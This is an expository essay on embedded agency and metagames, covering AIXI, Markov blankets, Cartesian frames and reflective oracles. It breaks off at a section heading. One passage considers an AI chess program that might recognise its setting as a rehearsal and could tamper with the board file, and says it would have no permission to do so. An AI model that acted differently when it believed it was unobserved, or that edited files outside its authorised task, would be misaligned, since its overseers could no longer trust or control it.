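# Embedded agency and the metagame: can an agent recognise the boundaries of the system it is in?

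## What is an embedded agent, and what is a metagame?

An embedded agent is an agent that is physically part of the world it acts on. In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is broadly any system that takes in observations and chooses actions in pursuit of some goal. Its environment is everything it observes and acts on. A person choosing a route to work, a warehouse robot and a program on a server are all embedded agents, since each consists of the same kind of matter as its surroundings and takes up only a small part of them. The term is needed because much of the mathematics of rational choice describes an agent that stands outside its environment.

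A metagame is the wider situation around a game, including who runs it, how they score it, and who can change its rules. A chess player learns the game by learning how the pieces move, and knows part of the metagame if they also know that a draw today would secure first prize and that the organisers are checking for hidden computers.

The two ideas raise the same practical difficulty. Nobody tells an agent inside a system where it or its task ends, or what further rules lie behind the ones it knows. It has to work these things out from the inside, with whatever evidence reaches it.

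### Alexei and Emmy

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), an informal survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduces the subject through two characters. The first, Alexei, plays a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him it is a function that takes in button presses and puts out pixels. He can hold every game it might be in his mind, in full, and is unsure only about which one he is playing. He never has to think about himself, because his brain is outside the game and nothing in the game can change it.

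Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic". Another common word is "Cartesian", after René Descartes, who held that mind and body are different substances. The best-known mathematical model of such an agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised. AIXI considers every computable environment, meaning every program that could turn its actions into observations and rewards. A program *n* bits long gets the weight 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight and simple environments count for most. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer could carry out the full calculation, so AIXI could not exist inside any of the computable environments it considers.

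Emmy lives in the world she is trying to affect, and she lacks each of the things that the theory grants to Alexei.

Emmy has no fixed channels for input and output. Alexei can imagine pressing different buttons and compare the results, but Emmy's choice is itself a fact about her world. She will take only one action, and it is hard to define what would have happened had she taken another. The world may also contain copies of her, or machines that predict her, in which case her decision has effects that don't go through any output channel.

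Bayesian reasoning, the usual account of learning from evidence, starts with a large set of possible worlds and rules out those that the observations contradict. Emmy cannot reason this way because she is smaller than her environment, so she cannot store a complete description of even one possible world.

She also has to include herself in her picture of the world. She can think about her own mind and try to improve it, which raises the question of how she could know that a change was an improvement and had not altered what she wanted. She is made of the same kind of parts as everything else, so they can break, and some may end up working against the rest.

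These differences overlap. For example, Emmy can improve herself only because she has parts, and she can meet her own copies only because the world is much larger than she is. Demski and Garrabrant still use the differences to divide the subject into four problem areas.

- Decision theory, for an embedded agent, asks how to compare possible actions when the agent's own choice is part of the world. If two robots run the same code and have had the same experiences, should one of them choose as though it were deciding for both?
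- The study of embedded world-models asks how an agent can build a useful picture of a world that is larger than the agent and contains it. Imagine mapping the final route of a road while the construction crew reads the map and builds so as to prove it wrong.
- Robust delegation is the problem of handing a goal to a more capable successor, which may be one's own future self, and having good reason to trust it. The successor has troubles too: an adult who sincerely tries to serve a toddler's goals may find that, with the right questions, the toddler seems to want almost anything.
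- Subsystem alignment means keeping the parts of an agent from pursuing aims of their own. A house-building agent that starts up a helper concerned only with stairs may get excellent stairs and a worse house.

The grouping is imperfect. Demski and Garrabrant put ontological crises, in which an agent finds that the things it values do not appear in a better model of the world, under embedded world-models. A reader of the forum version of *Embedded Agency* objected that a Cartesian agent could presumably have such a crisis too. The objection seems sound, because some of Emmy's troubles come from being wrong about the world, and an agent outside the world can also be wrong about it.

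The reference entry *Embedded Agency*, on the forum LessWrong, describes the subject as not yet a fully formalised research agenda. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) observes that researchers usually leave embeddedness out of the way they set up a problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, the environment typically has a limited capacity, and the designer can in principle enlarge the agent until it exceeds that limit. An embedded agent can't exceed its environment's capacity, because the environment has to hold the agent and everything else. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a case where the separation between agent and environment fails. If an AIXI agent meets another AIXI agent, its environment contains something uncomputable and so falls outside the class of environments that AIXI considers.

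### The senses of "metagame"

Alexei is separate from his environment only as long as the game is all he cares about. He is also sitting in a room, and the metagame is there. Somebody designed the game, somebody can turn it off, and perhaps a sister is counting his wins. He is a Cartesian agent with respect to the game, but he is as embedded in the room as Emmy is in her world.

Hemmingsen (2023), in *What is a Metagame?*, found at least four senses of "metagame" in the academic literature: the social life around a game, strategy that draws on matters outside the match, games that refer to other games, and games that people play on top of other games. In the last sense, for example, two people playing Monopoly with a group might also compete privately to build the most hotels.

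Three older uses of "metagame" are more common. One is from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice. Nigel Howard's 1971 book *Paradoxes of Rationality* used the word for the game that would exist if one player chose after the others, knowing their choices, as Boluk and LeMieux (2017) recount in *Metagaming*.

Competitive players use "metagame" to mean the strategies currently in favour and how to prepare for them. Boluk and LeMieux quote a StarCraft commentator who says that Korea, China, North America and Europe each have their own metagame, although the software is the same everywhere. Such strategy can extend beyond a single match. Hemmingsen cites research on chess tournaments in which everyone plays everyone. Two strong players in such a tournament can gain by agreeing in advance to draw with each other. Over two games, two draws earn each player the same points as a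 win and a loss, with less effort and risk, and leave both fresher for their other opponents.

In role-playing games, metagaming means letting a character act on something that only the player knows. *Metagaming*, a rules entry for the fantasy game Pathfinder, gives the example of a player who warns the group not to use divine spells on a monster because it is a rakshasa, whether or not the character has ever come across one. The entry treats some metagaming as harmless, such as having a wizard place a fireball with unrealistic precision so that its edge catches three enemies.

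The sense of "metagame" that matters for an embedded agent is closest to that of Garfield (1995), the designer of the card game Magic: The Gathering. He wrote in a magazine column that people take part in a metagame when they play games as parts of a larger game rather than as ends in themselves. A chess tournament is a metagame of chess, and pursuing a high rating across many tournaments is another. The larger game can reverse what counts as a good move in the smaller one. For example, a tired player may sensibly play for a draw, or even to lose, to save strength for later rounds. Garfield had learned this from Diplomacy, a board game of alliances. He stopped betraying his allies because his reputation carried over from one game to the next, and after that nobody could assume he was playing to win any particular game.

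Garfield's examples are mostly about what players want. For an agent trying to recognise its own situation, control matters at least as much, so the metagame includes whoever runs the game, keeps the score or can change the rules. The verb "to metagame" draws more on role-playing games. It means to reason about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario described in a task, as AI models now do.

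### One chess game and its layers

A game of chess on a computer has several layers of rules, one around another. FIDE, the international chess federation, has written down most of these layers for its official online events.

| Layer | What it settles | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| The rules of chess | How the pieces move and what counts as checkmate | FIDE |
| The program | Which moves the computer accepts, and when it ends the game | The people who write and run the software |
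| The score | How many points a result is worth | The organisers in advance, and the arbiter by way of penalties |
| The organisers and their purpose | Why the event takes place, and under what conditions | The organisers themselves |

A person playing chess online can easily confuse the rules with the program. FIDE's *Online Chess Regulations* require the program to accept only legal moves, so if a player tries to slide a bishop along a row, nothing happens. On a physical board, the player can make that move, but under the Laws of Chess that FIDE (2022) approved for in-person play, the arbiter (the official in charge) then restores the earlier position and gives the opponent two extra minutes. A second illegal move by the same player normally loses the game. In some rapid games, where one arbiter may be watching many boards, an illegal move stands if the arbiter does not step in and the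 opponent replies without objecting.

Boluk and LeMieux distinguish rules from mechanics. Rules are agreements that anyone can break at any moment, while mechanics are operations of the equipment that a player cannot switch off. A chess program turns only some of the rules into mechanics. FIDE also forbids players to consult notes or open unapproved applications during a game, but the program that checks the moves accepts any legal move, wherever it came from. A player who learned the rules only by finding out what the program rejects would learn how bishops move but not that outside help is banned.

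Similarly, the score depends on more than the play. FIDE's default is one point for a win, half a point for a draw and nothing for a loss, but organisers may set other values. An arbiter may overturn a draw that the program declared while checkmate was still possible, and may deduct points as a penalty. A player can appeal even against a result that the program set and the arbiter approved, unless the event's regulations rule it out.

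The player at the board sees almost nothing of the organisers. The organisers may want to find the strongest player in a region, or they may be testing new software for catching cheats and care little who wins. Every move in the game could be the same in both cases.

If one of the players is an AI program running on the same computer as the chess software, five questions that a person at a board seldom has to ask need separate answers.

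One question is where the agent ends. Its code and stored notes are on the same disk as the file that records the board position, and there is no physical difference between the bytes that make up the player and those that make up the board.

The agent also has to find out what the rules are. If nobody has described them, it can only infer them from the history of accepted and rejected moves, which doesn't reveal any rule that the software does not enforce.

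The result message on the screen, the arbiter's ruling and the opinion of an engineer who reads the logs a week later may differ, and any of them might determine what happens to the program next.

Whether the surroundings are real is a separate question. The opponent could be a person in a rated event or a script in a rehearsal, and a script can send the same moves as a person, with the same pauses.

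The last question concerns the task's scope, meaning the systems and actions that the people who set the task have authorised. The program may be able to write to the file that records the position, but whether it has permission to do so depends on the organisers' instructions. Answering one of the five questions need not settle another. A program could correctly conclude that its opponent is a script and that the whole event is a rehearsal, and it would still have no permission to edit the file.

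## Where does an agent end and its environment begin?

When a chess program runs on the same computer as its board, you can't tell from the bytes on the disk which ones belong to the player. Living things have physical boundaries, such as a person's skin or a cell's membrane, but people also think with the help of notebooks and carry huge numbers of microbes inside them. Researchers have tried to define the line using statistics, the options open to an agent, and cause and effect. These methods all rest on real facts, such as which things influence which, but most of them give an answer only after somebody has chosen what to include in the description and how finely to describe it.

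### Markov blankets

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that screens off what is inside it from what is outside. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term in 1988 as a tool for reasoning with probabilities. Inside and outside may be strongly correlated, but anyone who already knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. If *I* stands for the inside, *E* for the outside and *B* for the blanket, the condition is

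p(I, E | B) = p(I | B) × p(E | B)

*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a burglar alarm. A burglar or a neighbour's cat can cause movement in a house, which sets off the alarm. A power surge sometimes sets it off too. Two neighbours, Gloria and John, phone the owner when they hear the alarm, but John has tinnitus and occasionally phones when it is silent.

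The blanket around John's call consists of the alarm and the tinnitus. Once the owner knows about both, learning that there was a burglar does not help her predict whether John will phone. The blanket around movement consists of the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surge. The surge is not directly connected to movement, but if the alarm has gone off, learning that there was no surge makes movement more likely. In a network like this one, where the arrows of influence never form a loop, a variable's blanket contains its direct causes, its direct effects, and any other direct causes of those effects.

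In *Life as we know it* (2013), the neuroscientist Karl Friston used the Markov blanket to divide a living thing and its surroundings into four groups of states. Internal states lie inside the blanket and external states outside it. The blanket itself consists of sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. In a cell, the surface of the membrane can serve as the sensory states and the protein filaments beneath it as the active states. Friston argued that a candle flame has no blanket, because the gas streaming off its surface destroys any pattern of molecular interactions almost at once.

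Friston's larger claim is that anything with a blanket will look as if it is inferring the state of the world outside and acting to preserve itself, provided that its behaviour settles into a stable long-run pattern. This claim is part of the free energy principle, a theory that living things act to limit how surprising their sensory states are. Jan Kulveit, who studies systems made up of people and AIs, used a cup of tea to explain the idea to Filan in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*. If a person predicts that they will be holding a cup but is not holding one, they can remove the error by giving up the prediction or by picking up the cup. Kulveit was sympathetic to the project but unsure whether extending it to all living things went too far.

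To show that blankets can form without a designer, Friston simulated a "primordial soup" of particles that affected one another only at short range. Once the soup had settled, he took the eight most densely connected particles as the inside and traced their blanket, which surrounded them like a membrane. *The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) added that blankets can nest, since cells with their own blankets form an organism that also has one. It concluded that every living system has a blanket. *Multiscale integration*, an article on the boundaries of cognitive systems, equates a cell's blanket with its outer membrane.

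### Too many blankets

If Markov blankets nest, it is unclear which one marks the edge of the agent. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy places the mind's input boundary at the sense receptors and its output boundary mainly at the spinal cord. Clark, in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, replies that an organism has many blankets and that they move.

A spider's web is outside its body but is part of the system that feeds it. A blind person's cane extends their senses while they are using it, but once lost, it is an object they have to find. A caterpillar survives becoming a butterfly, but its body, diet and way of moving change, so no single Markov blanket lasts through its life. Each microbe in a human body has its own blanket, and the person could lose many of these microbes without harm.

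Clark concludes that no Markov blanket is privileged and that people pick one to suit what they want to explain. After eye surgery to replace a lens, for example, perhaps only a surgeon would care about the boundary between the new lens and the nerves behind it. The boundaries can still be real, just as a country's border is real even though the country is also divided into counties. But finding a blanket can't, by itself, settle where a particular agent ends.

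Bruineberg and colleagues make the more basic objection that a blanket belongs to a statistical model and may not correspond to anything in the thing modelled. They compare it to a contour line, which is useful on a map but doesn't exist on the hillside. They propose calling the statistical tool a "Pearl blanket" and the supposed physical border a "Friston blanket", and argue that the tool's success is not evidence that the border exists.

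Their main example is the knee-jerk reflex. A tap from a doctor's hammer and a command from the patient's brain can each make the same spinal neurons fire, which moves the leg. If the command is internal, then by the rule from the alarm network the hammer belongs to the patient's blanket, because it is another cause of the firing that the command produces. Counting the spinal neurons as internal too doesn't help, because anyone who moves the leg by kicking it then joins the blanket for the same reason. Leaving out these other causes would give the patient a more sensible boundary, but that boundary would no longer be a Markov blanket.

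A more detailed model would put the tendon and the muscle between the hammer and the neurons, and the hammer would no longer be part of the blanket. But there is always a cause closer to the brain, down to the chemicals at the last synapse, so the boundary moves whenever somebody refines the model. The soup simulation involved similar choices. Friston chose how many particles to call internal, and he counted only electrochemical influences when tracing the blanket, although the particles also pushed one another. Since all the forces were short-range, it is not surprising that the blanket formed a ring.

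In reply, Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, argued that the two kinds of blanket are one mathematical object in two settings, just as the number 1 is the same number among the whole numbers, where its nearest neighbours are 0 and 2, and among the real numbers, where it has infinitely many closer ones. Ramstead also denied that the theory needs blankets to be real borders, since scientific models can be useful fictions. That answer protects the mathematics but gives up the more exciting claim, because a useful fiction cannot settle where an organism really ends. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, welcomed the distinction but saw a continuum between blankets as tools and blankets as real things.

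Researchers also disagree about how common blankets are. According to *One person's modus ponens* (2022), essentially every system with enough variables has one, provided the definition allows "soft" blankets that do not completely separate the inside from the outside. Even a candle flame might then qualify. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) examines two standard models of systems that are out of equilibrium, as all living things are, and questions the assumption that a blanket appears wherever inside and outside have no direct connection. Either result would be a problem for Friston's original argument, because if blankets are rare, some living things may lack them, and if nearly everything has one, they don't distinguish an agent from a flame.

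### Cartesian frames

One can draw the boundary between agent and environment anywhere and work out what follows, rather than try to find it. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) provides the mathematics for this approach. A Cartesian frame over a set of possible worlds *W* has three parts: a set *A* of options for the agent, a set *E* of options for the environment, and a rule that assigns a world in *W* to every pair (*a*, *e*). A small frame can be written as a table, with the agent's options as rows, the environment's as columns, and a world in each cell.

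For example, a staircase light has one switch at the top of the stairs and one at the bottom, and is on when both are in the same position. We can treat a person at the bottom who can't see the top as the agent, and the upstairs switch as part of the environment.

| | Upstairs switch up | Upstairs switch down |
|---|---|---|
| **Downstairs switch up** | Light on | Light off |
| **Downstairs switch down** | Light off | Light on |

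An agent can ensure a property if at least one of its rows has that property in every column, and can prevent it if at least one row lacks it in every column. The agent controls the property if it can do both. The person at the bottom controls the position of the downstairs switch, but they don't control the light, because each row has one cell with the light on and one with it off.

Redrawing the line can change what the agent controls. Swapping the rows and columns gives what Garrabrant and colleagues call the dual frame, in which the agent controls the upstairs switch and the downstairs one is part of the environment. The agent still doesn't control the light. If the line goes around both switches, as it might for two people who always act together, the agent has four options and the environment has only one. This larger agent controls the light, although neither person could alone.

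We could also draw the line to include the eyes of the person downstairs, who can then look at the upstairs switch before acting. This adds two rows to the table. One is "copy the upstairs switch", which always turns the light on, and the other is "do the opposite", which always turns it off. The upstairs switch is now observable. In this framework, an agent can observe a property if, for any two of its options, it also has an option that works like the first when the property holds and like the second when it doesn't. The person also now controls the light, even though they still can't touch the upstairs switch.

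An agent can't both control and observe the same property. If it could do both with a light, it could choose to turn the light off in exactly the cases where the light ends up on, which is a contradiction. So if moving the boundary between agent and environment turns something the agent responds to into something it decides, the agent can no longer respond to it.

*Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) extends frames to several agents and describes a weaker kind of control, in which a property is "manageable" if one agent can bring it about with a given level of confidence, provided the others behave in particular ways. For example, someone who is 95% sure that the family upstairs leaves its switch up can manage the light without seeing anything.

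The framework also covers agents inside agents. A company can be described as one agent or, in more detail, as a set of departments, each with fewer options than the whole company. In the same sense, an agent that has made a commitment is part of the agent it was before, because it has given up some of its options.

Frames make the line between agent and environment easy to move, but each frame still has a clean line, which is why they are called Cartesian. Garrabrant and colleagues introduce them with Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put money in a closed box only if it expected the player to take that box and leave a second one. The frame is a table whose rows are the player's two choices and whose columns are whether the closed box has money in it. If the predictor is never wrong, two of the four cells describe worlds that cannot happen. The table treats the choice as independent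 of what is in the box, which may be false for an embedded agent.

### A causal test for agents

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if those actions had different effects. A firm that learns its customers have become more sensitive to price will set a different price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may block the water perfectly, but it would not change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

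Their simplest example is a mouse on a row of three squares. It starts in the middle and chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. A mouse that chooses right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and one that chooses left gets it with probability 0.30.

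Now suppose an experimenter puts the cheese on the right only 10% of the time and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. The two probabilities swap, and a mouse that wants cheese starts choosing left. It would also switch if the experimenter instead left the cheese alone and changed the ice so that the mouse slipped three times out of four.

Further experiments can show what the mouse wants. If the experimenter makes the cheese arrive regardless of where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops adapting to changes in the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. If the mouse's choice no longer affects anything, it stops adapting to the cheese as well, which shows that it had been choosing for the sake of the consequences. Kenton and colleagues turned these tests into an algorithm that labels each variable as a decision, a goal or neither, and works out which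 decisions belong to the same agent. They proved that the algorithm gives the right answer under certain assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally and that the experimenter can change how each variable responds to its causes in ways the agents can learn about.

The algorithm can still mistake two agents for one, as it does when a person and a robot share exactly the same goal. Its answer also depends on how detailed the description of the system is. In a common design for learning systems, called actor-critic, one component chooses actions and another predicts their rewards. The algorithm finds two agents with different goals in a detailed description of this design but only one agent in a coarser description, and Kenton and colleagues regard both as accurate. The choice of variables also affects the result. If the experimenter leaves the cheese out of the model, the mouse's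 position will look like its goal.

Under this test, an agent can also include the process that designed it. If a heater began to cool the room, its thermostat would carry on as before, so the thermostat alone fails the test. Its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. Kenton and colleagues count the training of a reinforcement learning system as an agent but not, in general, the frozen policy it produces. A trained language model is a less clear case, because its weights are fixed but it may well press a different button if told in its prompt that two buttons have been swapped.

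*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) gives a rival definition that ignores how a system came about. A machine qualifies if someone can consistently interpret its internal states as beliefs about a problem in which part of the situation is hidden, and its behaviour as a solution to that problem. A frozen policy can qualify. But the problem in the interpretation need not match the machine's real surroundings, and even a machine with no outputs can have "actions" that exist only in the interpretation. This is a serious drawback for finding where an agent meets its world, and Kenton and colleagues' insistence on real experiments looks like the better choice.

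### Leaky boundaries and useful abstractions

In a 2022 series of essays, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch defined boundaries in a way that allows them to be imperfect. Like Friston, he divides a system and its surroundings into an inside, an environment and a boundary with an active and a passive part. Information leaks in if the current state of the environment helps to predict the next state of the inside or the active boundary, even for someone who already knows the current state of the inside and the boundary. Information leaks out if the current state of the inside similarly helps to predict the next state of the environment or the passive boundary. A perfect boundary has no leaks, and a good one has few.

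This definition has two advantages over the static blanket. It allows a boundary to be better or worse, which suits cells and countries, and it doesn't make the doctor's hammer part of the patient merely because the hammer shares an effect with the patient's brain. Critch was also interested in boundaries as things to respect. Piercing a cell membrane, breaking into a house and invading a country all cross a boundary without using the channels the system controls. Under this definition, somebody still has to propose a division of the world before anyone can measure how much it leaks.

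One way to choose a division is to ask which descriptions let an observer ignore the most detail and still predict well. Engineers can predict the pressure of a gas from its temperature, volume and amount, without tracking individual molecules. An agent may be the same kind of abstraction. An observer who thinks of part of a computer as "a player trying to win at chess" can predict, without knowing the code, that it will take an undefended queen. No similarly simple description would help the observer predict a random selection of bytes from the same disk.

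On this view, the line between agent and environment is somewhat blurry but not arbitrary. Once an observer has chosen what to predict, the world determines which details they can safely ignore. For example, "a player trying to win" is a poor abstraction for predicting how much electricity the computer will use. An abstraction of the whole agent isn't always enough either, because an agent that has to keep its own parts in order can't ignore what they are doing. The main weakness is that nobody has a general method for finding the right abstraction in a physical system, so for now the view is more a research programme than a test of where an agent ends.

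### Finding the line from inside

An outside observer with enough access could apply any of the worked-out definitions. The causal test is the most practical where experiments are easy to run, as they are in software. Someone running a chess program in a simulation could change what a win requires, let the program learn about the change, and see whether its play adapted. Markov blankets and Critch's boundaries require less interference but more data, because the observer must record both sides of a proposed boundary for long enough to estimate how they depend on each other.

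An agent can't collect that data about itself. Everything it learns about the outside reaches it through its own senses, which are part of the blanket, so it has no separate record of the outside to compare with its inside. It could assume a model of the world and work out where its blanket would be, but the accuracy of the answer would depend on the accuracy of the model.

Cartesian frames are also hard for an agent to fill in from inside. It can try its options and notice what reliably follows, but an option ensures an outcome only if the outcome follows in every column, including those the agent has never encountered. The person on the stairs might conclude after a month that their switch controls the light, because nobody upstairs had touched the other switch. To apply the causal test, an agent would have to discover what it would do if its actions had different effects. A program could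 perhaps run a copy of itself in an altered world, but otherwise it would have to rely on its model of itself.

An agent has an advantage over a passive observer because it can act and see what changes. A robot that sends a command to its arm and sees an arm move learns something about itself that it could not have learned by only watching the arm. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022), a commentary on Bruineberg and colleagues' article, treats this ability to act as central. It argues that an agent needs a causal picture of its own boundary, as well as of the world, to work out the consequences of its actions, and it therefore locates the blanket "in the eye of the beholder".

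Acting shows the agent what it can affect, which is not quite the same as what it is. A chess program might read its stored notes and the board file before each move and write to both afterwards. Both files would respond to its actions and influence its next choice. The program could not find out by experimenting in this way which file was its memory and which was the board, because that depends on how the organisers use them.

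## Can an agent fit itself into its own model of the world?

Even if the chess program could identify which file was its memory and which was the board, it would still need a model of the computer to plan ahead, and the computer contains the program. If the program leaves itself out of the model, it can't predict the effects of its own activity, such as a long search slowing the machine and using up its time on the clock. But it can't model everything in the computer either, because the full model wouldn't fit in its memory, which is only part of that computer.

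*Embedded World-Models*, a chapter of the survey Demski and Garrabrant wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains the problem in terms of size. A model that recorded every detail of the world would also record every detail of the agent, so the agent's model of itself would be as big as the whole agent. But the model is only part of the agent, which also needs room for its goals and planning machinery.

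A short description can sometimes stand in for something large. The logician Stephen Kleene proved that a program can even obtain a complete copy of its own code. An agent might know the exact laws of physics and the exact initial state of the universe, but it could still work out only a few of the consequences, and those only roughly. Bayesian reasoning scores a hypothesis by how likely it made the evidence, so an agent that can't work out what a hypothesis implies doesn't know how much credit to give it.

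Many results about Bayesian learning assume realizability, which means that the agent's hypotheses include the true world, with a starting probability above zero. An agent smaller than its world can't rely on this assumption.

### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent considers only two possibilities: that it lands heads 30% of the time, or 60% of the time. The agent starts out thinking them equally likely and then sees 50 heads in 100 tosses. Each head is twice as likely if the true figure is 60%, and each tail is 4/7 as likely, so the evidence favours 60% by

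(0.6/0.3)⁵⁰ × (0.4/0.7)⁵⁰ = (8/7)⁵⁰ ≈ 794 to 1

The agent is now 99.9% sure of a false hypothesis, and more evidence makes it surer. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the odds for that hypothesis are about 10²⁹ to 1. The agent can't tell from these probabilities that both hypotheses are wrong. If it had also considered a fair coin, the first 100 tosses would have favoured that hypothesis over the 60% one by nearly 8 to 1.

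With other hypotheses, the agent may never settle. Suppose the coin is fair, but the agent considers only a 40% or 60% chance of heads. The odds for 60% are 1.5 raised to the power of heads minus tails. When heads are ten ahead, the agent favours 60% by about 58 to 1, and when tails are ten ahead, it favours 40% by the same amount. Because the lead will keep switching between heads and tails, the agent will keep switching between confidence in 60% and confidence in 40%, both of which are wrong. MIRI lists this among several failures that can occur when none of the agent's hypotheses is true. The agent may also badly misjudge averages and hidden quantities, or misidentify causes.

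The agent still has one guarantee. It gave the 60% hypothesis a starting probability of one half, so it gives any series of tosses at least half the probability that this hypothesis does. On the logarithmic scale researchers use to score predictions, its total score can never fall more than one bit behind that of its best hypothesis. That may be enough for an agent that only wants to predict, but an agent trying to find out what system it is in needs more, because it could predict the tosses fairly well for years and still be wrong about the coin.

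### AIXI and the anvil

AIXI tries to avoid such failures by considering every computable environment. At each step it takes an action *a* and receives a percept *e*, which consists of an observation and a reward *r*. If it plans as far as step *m*, it chooses its action at step *t* by the rule

aₜ = arg max(aₜ) Σ(eₜ) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₜ + … + rₘ] × ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ)

where

ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) = Σ(p) 2^−ℓ(p)

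The second line covers learning by adding up the weights of all programs *p* that would print exactly these percepts given these actions, where ℓ(p) is the length of *p* in bits. In the first line, which covers planning, each Σ averages over the possible next percepts and each max picks the best action at that point, so the whole expression accounts for every possible future up to step *m*.

For example, suppose only two programs fit everything AIXI has seen. One is 10 bits long and predicts a reward for pressing the left button, and the other is 12 bits long and predicts a reward for pressing the right. Their weights are 2⁻¹⁰ and 2⁻¹², a ratio of 4 to 1, so AIXI presses the left button.

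AIXI does not strictly have to assume that the world is computable. By the same reasoning as with the coin, its predictions can't fall far behind those of any computable predictor, whatever the world is like. But good predictions don't guarantee good actions, and the proofs that AIXI acts well do assume realizability. MIRI describes two such proofs. One supposes that the environment is a random draw from AIXI's starting beliefs, which makes the result true almost by definition. The other applies to a modified AIXI that acts partly at random, in environments that behave like a program with access to coin flips.

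AIXI is uncomputable, so it can't be one of its own hypotheses. If its planning horizon is unlimited, no program can compute it exactly, even by making guesses that eventually settle on the right answer.

The formula also places AIXI outside the world. Each program that models the environment takes AIXI's actions as input, and nothing inside the program can change how AIXI chooses them. Because the formula has another max at every later step, AIXI plans as if it will still exist and choose the best action at each one.

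Researchers call the result the anvil problem, after an agent that considers dropping an anvil on its own head. AIXI can consider programs in which the rewards or percepts stop once the anvil falls, but it cannot represent an anvil that damages its own decision process.

Suppose a chess program built like AIXI could free disk space by overwriting the file that contains its code for choosing moves. When it predicts the consequences, it assumes that its formula will keep supplying excellent moves after the file is gone. At best, it could represent the damage as a fault outside itself, such as the board starting to ignore its moves. It would have to learn this by watching other programs, because overwriting its own file would destroy it.

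MIRI suggests that an agent might instead keep knowledge of itself from introspection, hypotheses about the universe, and a "bridging hypothesis" about which part of the universe the introspection describes. But MIRI also doubts that this is the right structure, since babies do not seem to learn that way.

In Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's most extreme model, the agent is just a collection of bits in the memory of the machine that runs the universe, where anything can overwrite it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, agree that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. MIRI objects that using the model means judging agents from the viewpoint of a superintelligent designer outside the universe, which embedded agents can't take.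 Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, took a more practical approach, proposing that agents with limited resources should model themselves, partly so that they could judge the value of extra computing power.

### Agents that model each other

Game theorists call realizability a "grain of truth", and it is much harder to get when the world contains other agents. If an agent is predicting a coin, we can repair its beliefs by adding the missing hypothesis. But when two players are trying to predict each other, adding a hypothesis to one player's beliefs can change how that player acts, and the other player's hypotheses may not include the new behaviour.

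Suppose each player has a list of strategies that the other might be following, gives each one some probability, and works out the best reply. The first player's best reply may not be on the second player's list. If we add it, the second player's beliefs change, and their new best reply may be missing from the first player's list. Adding that one changes the first player's reply in turn. The problem goes away only if each player's list already contains the other's best reply.

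A solution would be valuable because Bayesian players with a grain of truth who play the same game repeatedly end up close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing only their own strategy. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved this in 1993, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* recounts.

Simulating the other player doesn't help, because if both players do it, each simulation contains another simulation, without end. In rock-paper-scissors, perfect prediction can even be contradictory. If each player predicted the other's move and used that to win, at least one of the predictions would have to be wrong. The players can avoid this by choosing at random, playing each move with probability one third. Both can then know the other's strategy exactly, and neither can exploit it.

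Reflective oracles apply the same remedy to programs in general. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer, such as whether any given program will ever halt. Normally an oracle can't answer such questions about machines that consult it. Those questions need a stronger oracle, which has the same limitation. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano showed in 2015 that a reflective oracle can answer questions about machines that consult that same oracle.

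The questions all have the form "Is the probability that machine *M* outputs 1 greater than *p*?" The oracle has to answer yes if the probability is greater than *p* and no if it is smaller. If the two are equal, it may answer at random.

This last rule prevents contradictions. For example, a machine could query the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the machine would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the machine would always output 1, so either answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers by flipping a fair coin, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly one half. Because this equals the threshold, the rules allow a random answer and there is no contradiction.

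With a reflective oracle, AIXI can consider every environment that a machine with the oracle could run. An AIXI that uses the oracle is itself such a machine, so two of these agents, called reflective AIXIs, can each include the other among its hypotheses. This solves the grain-of-truth problem for them and lets them treat other agents as ordinary parts of the environment.

Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underrated approach. They point out that a program can approximate some reflective oracles through guesses that eventually settle, which is better than anyone has managed for exact AIXI. Their main reservation is that a reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would think about improving itself. MIRI similarly objects that the agent knows every consequence of its beliefs, whereas a real agent doesn't, and that logic further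 limits what a real agent can prove about its own reasoning.

### An AIXI that predicts its own actions

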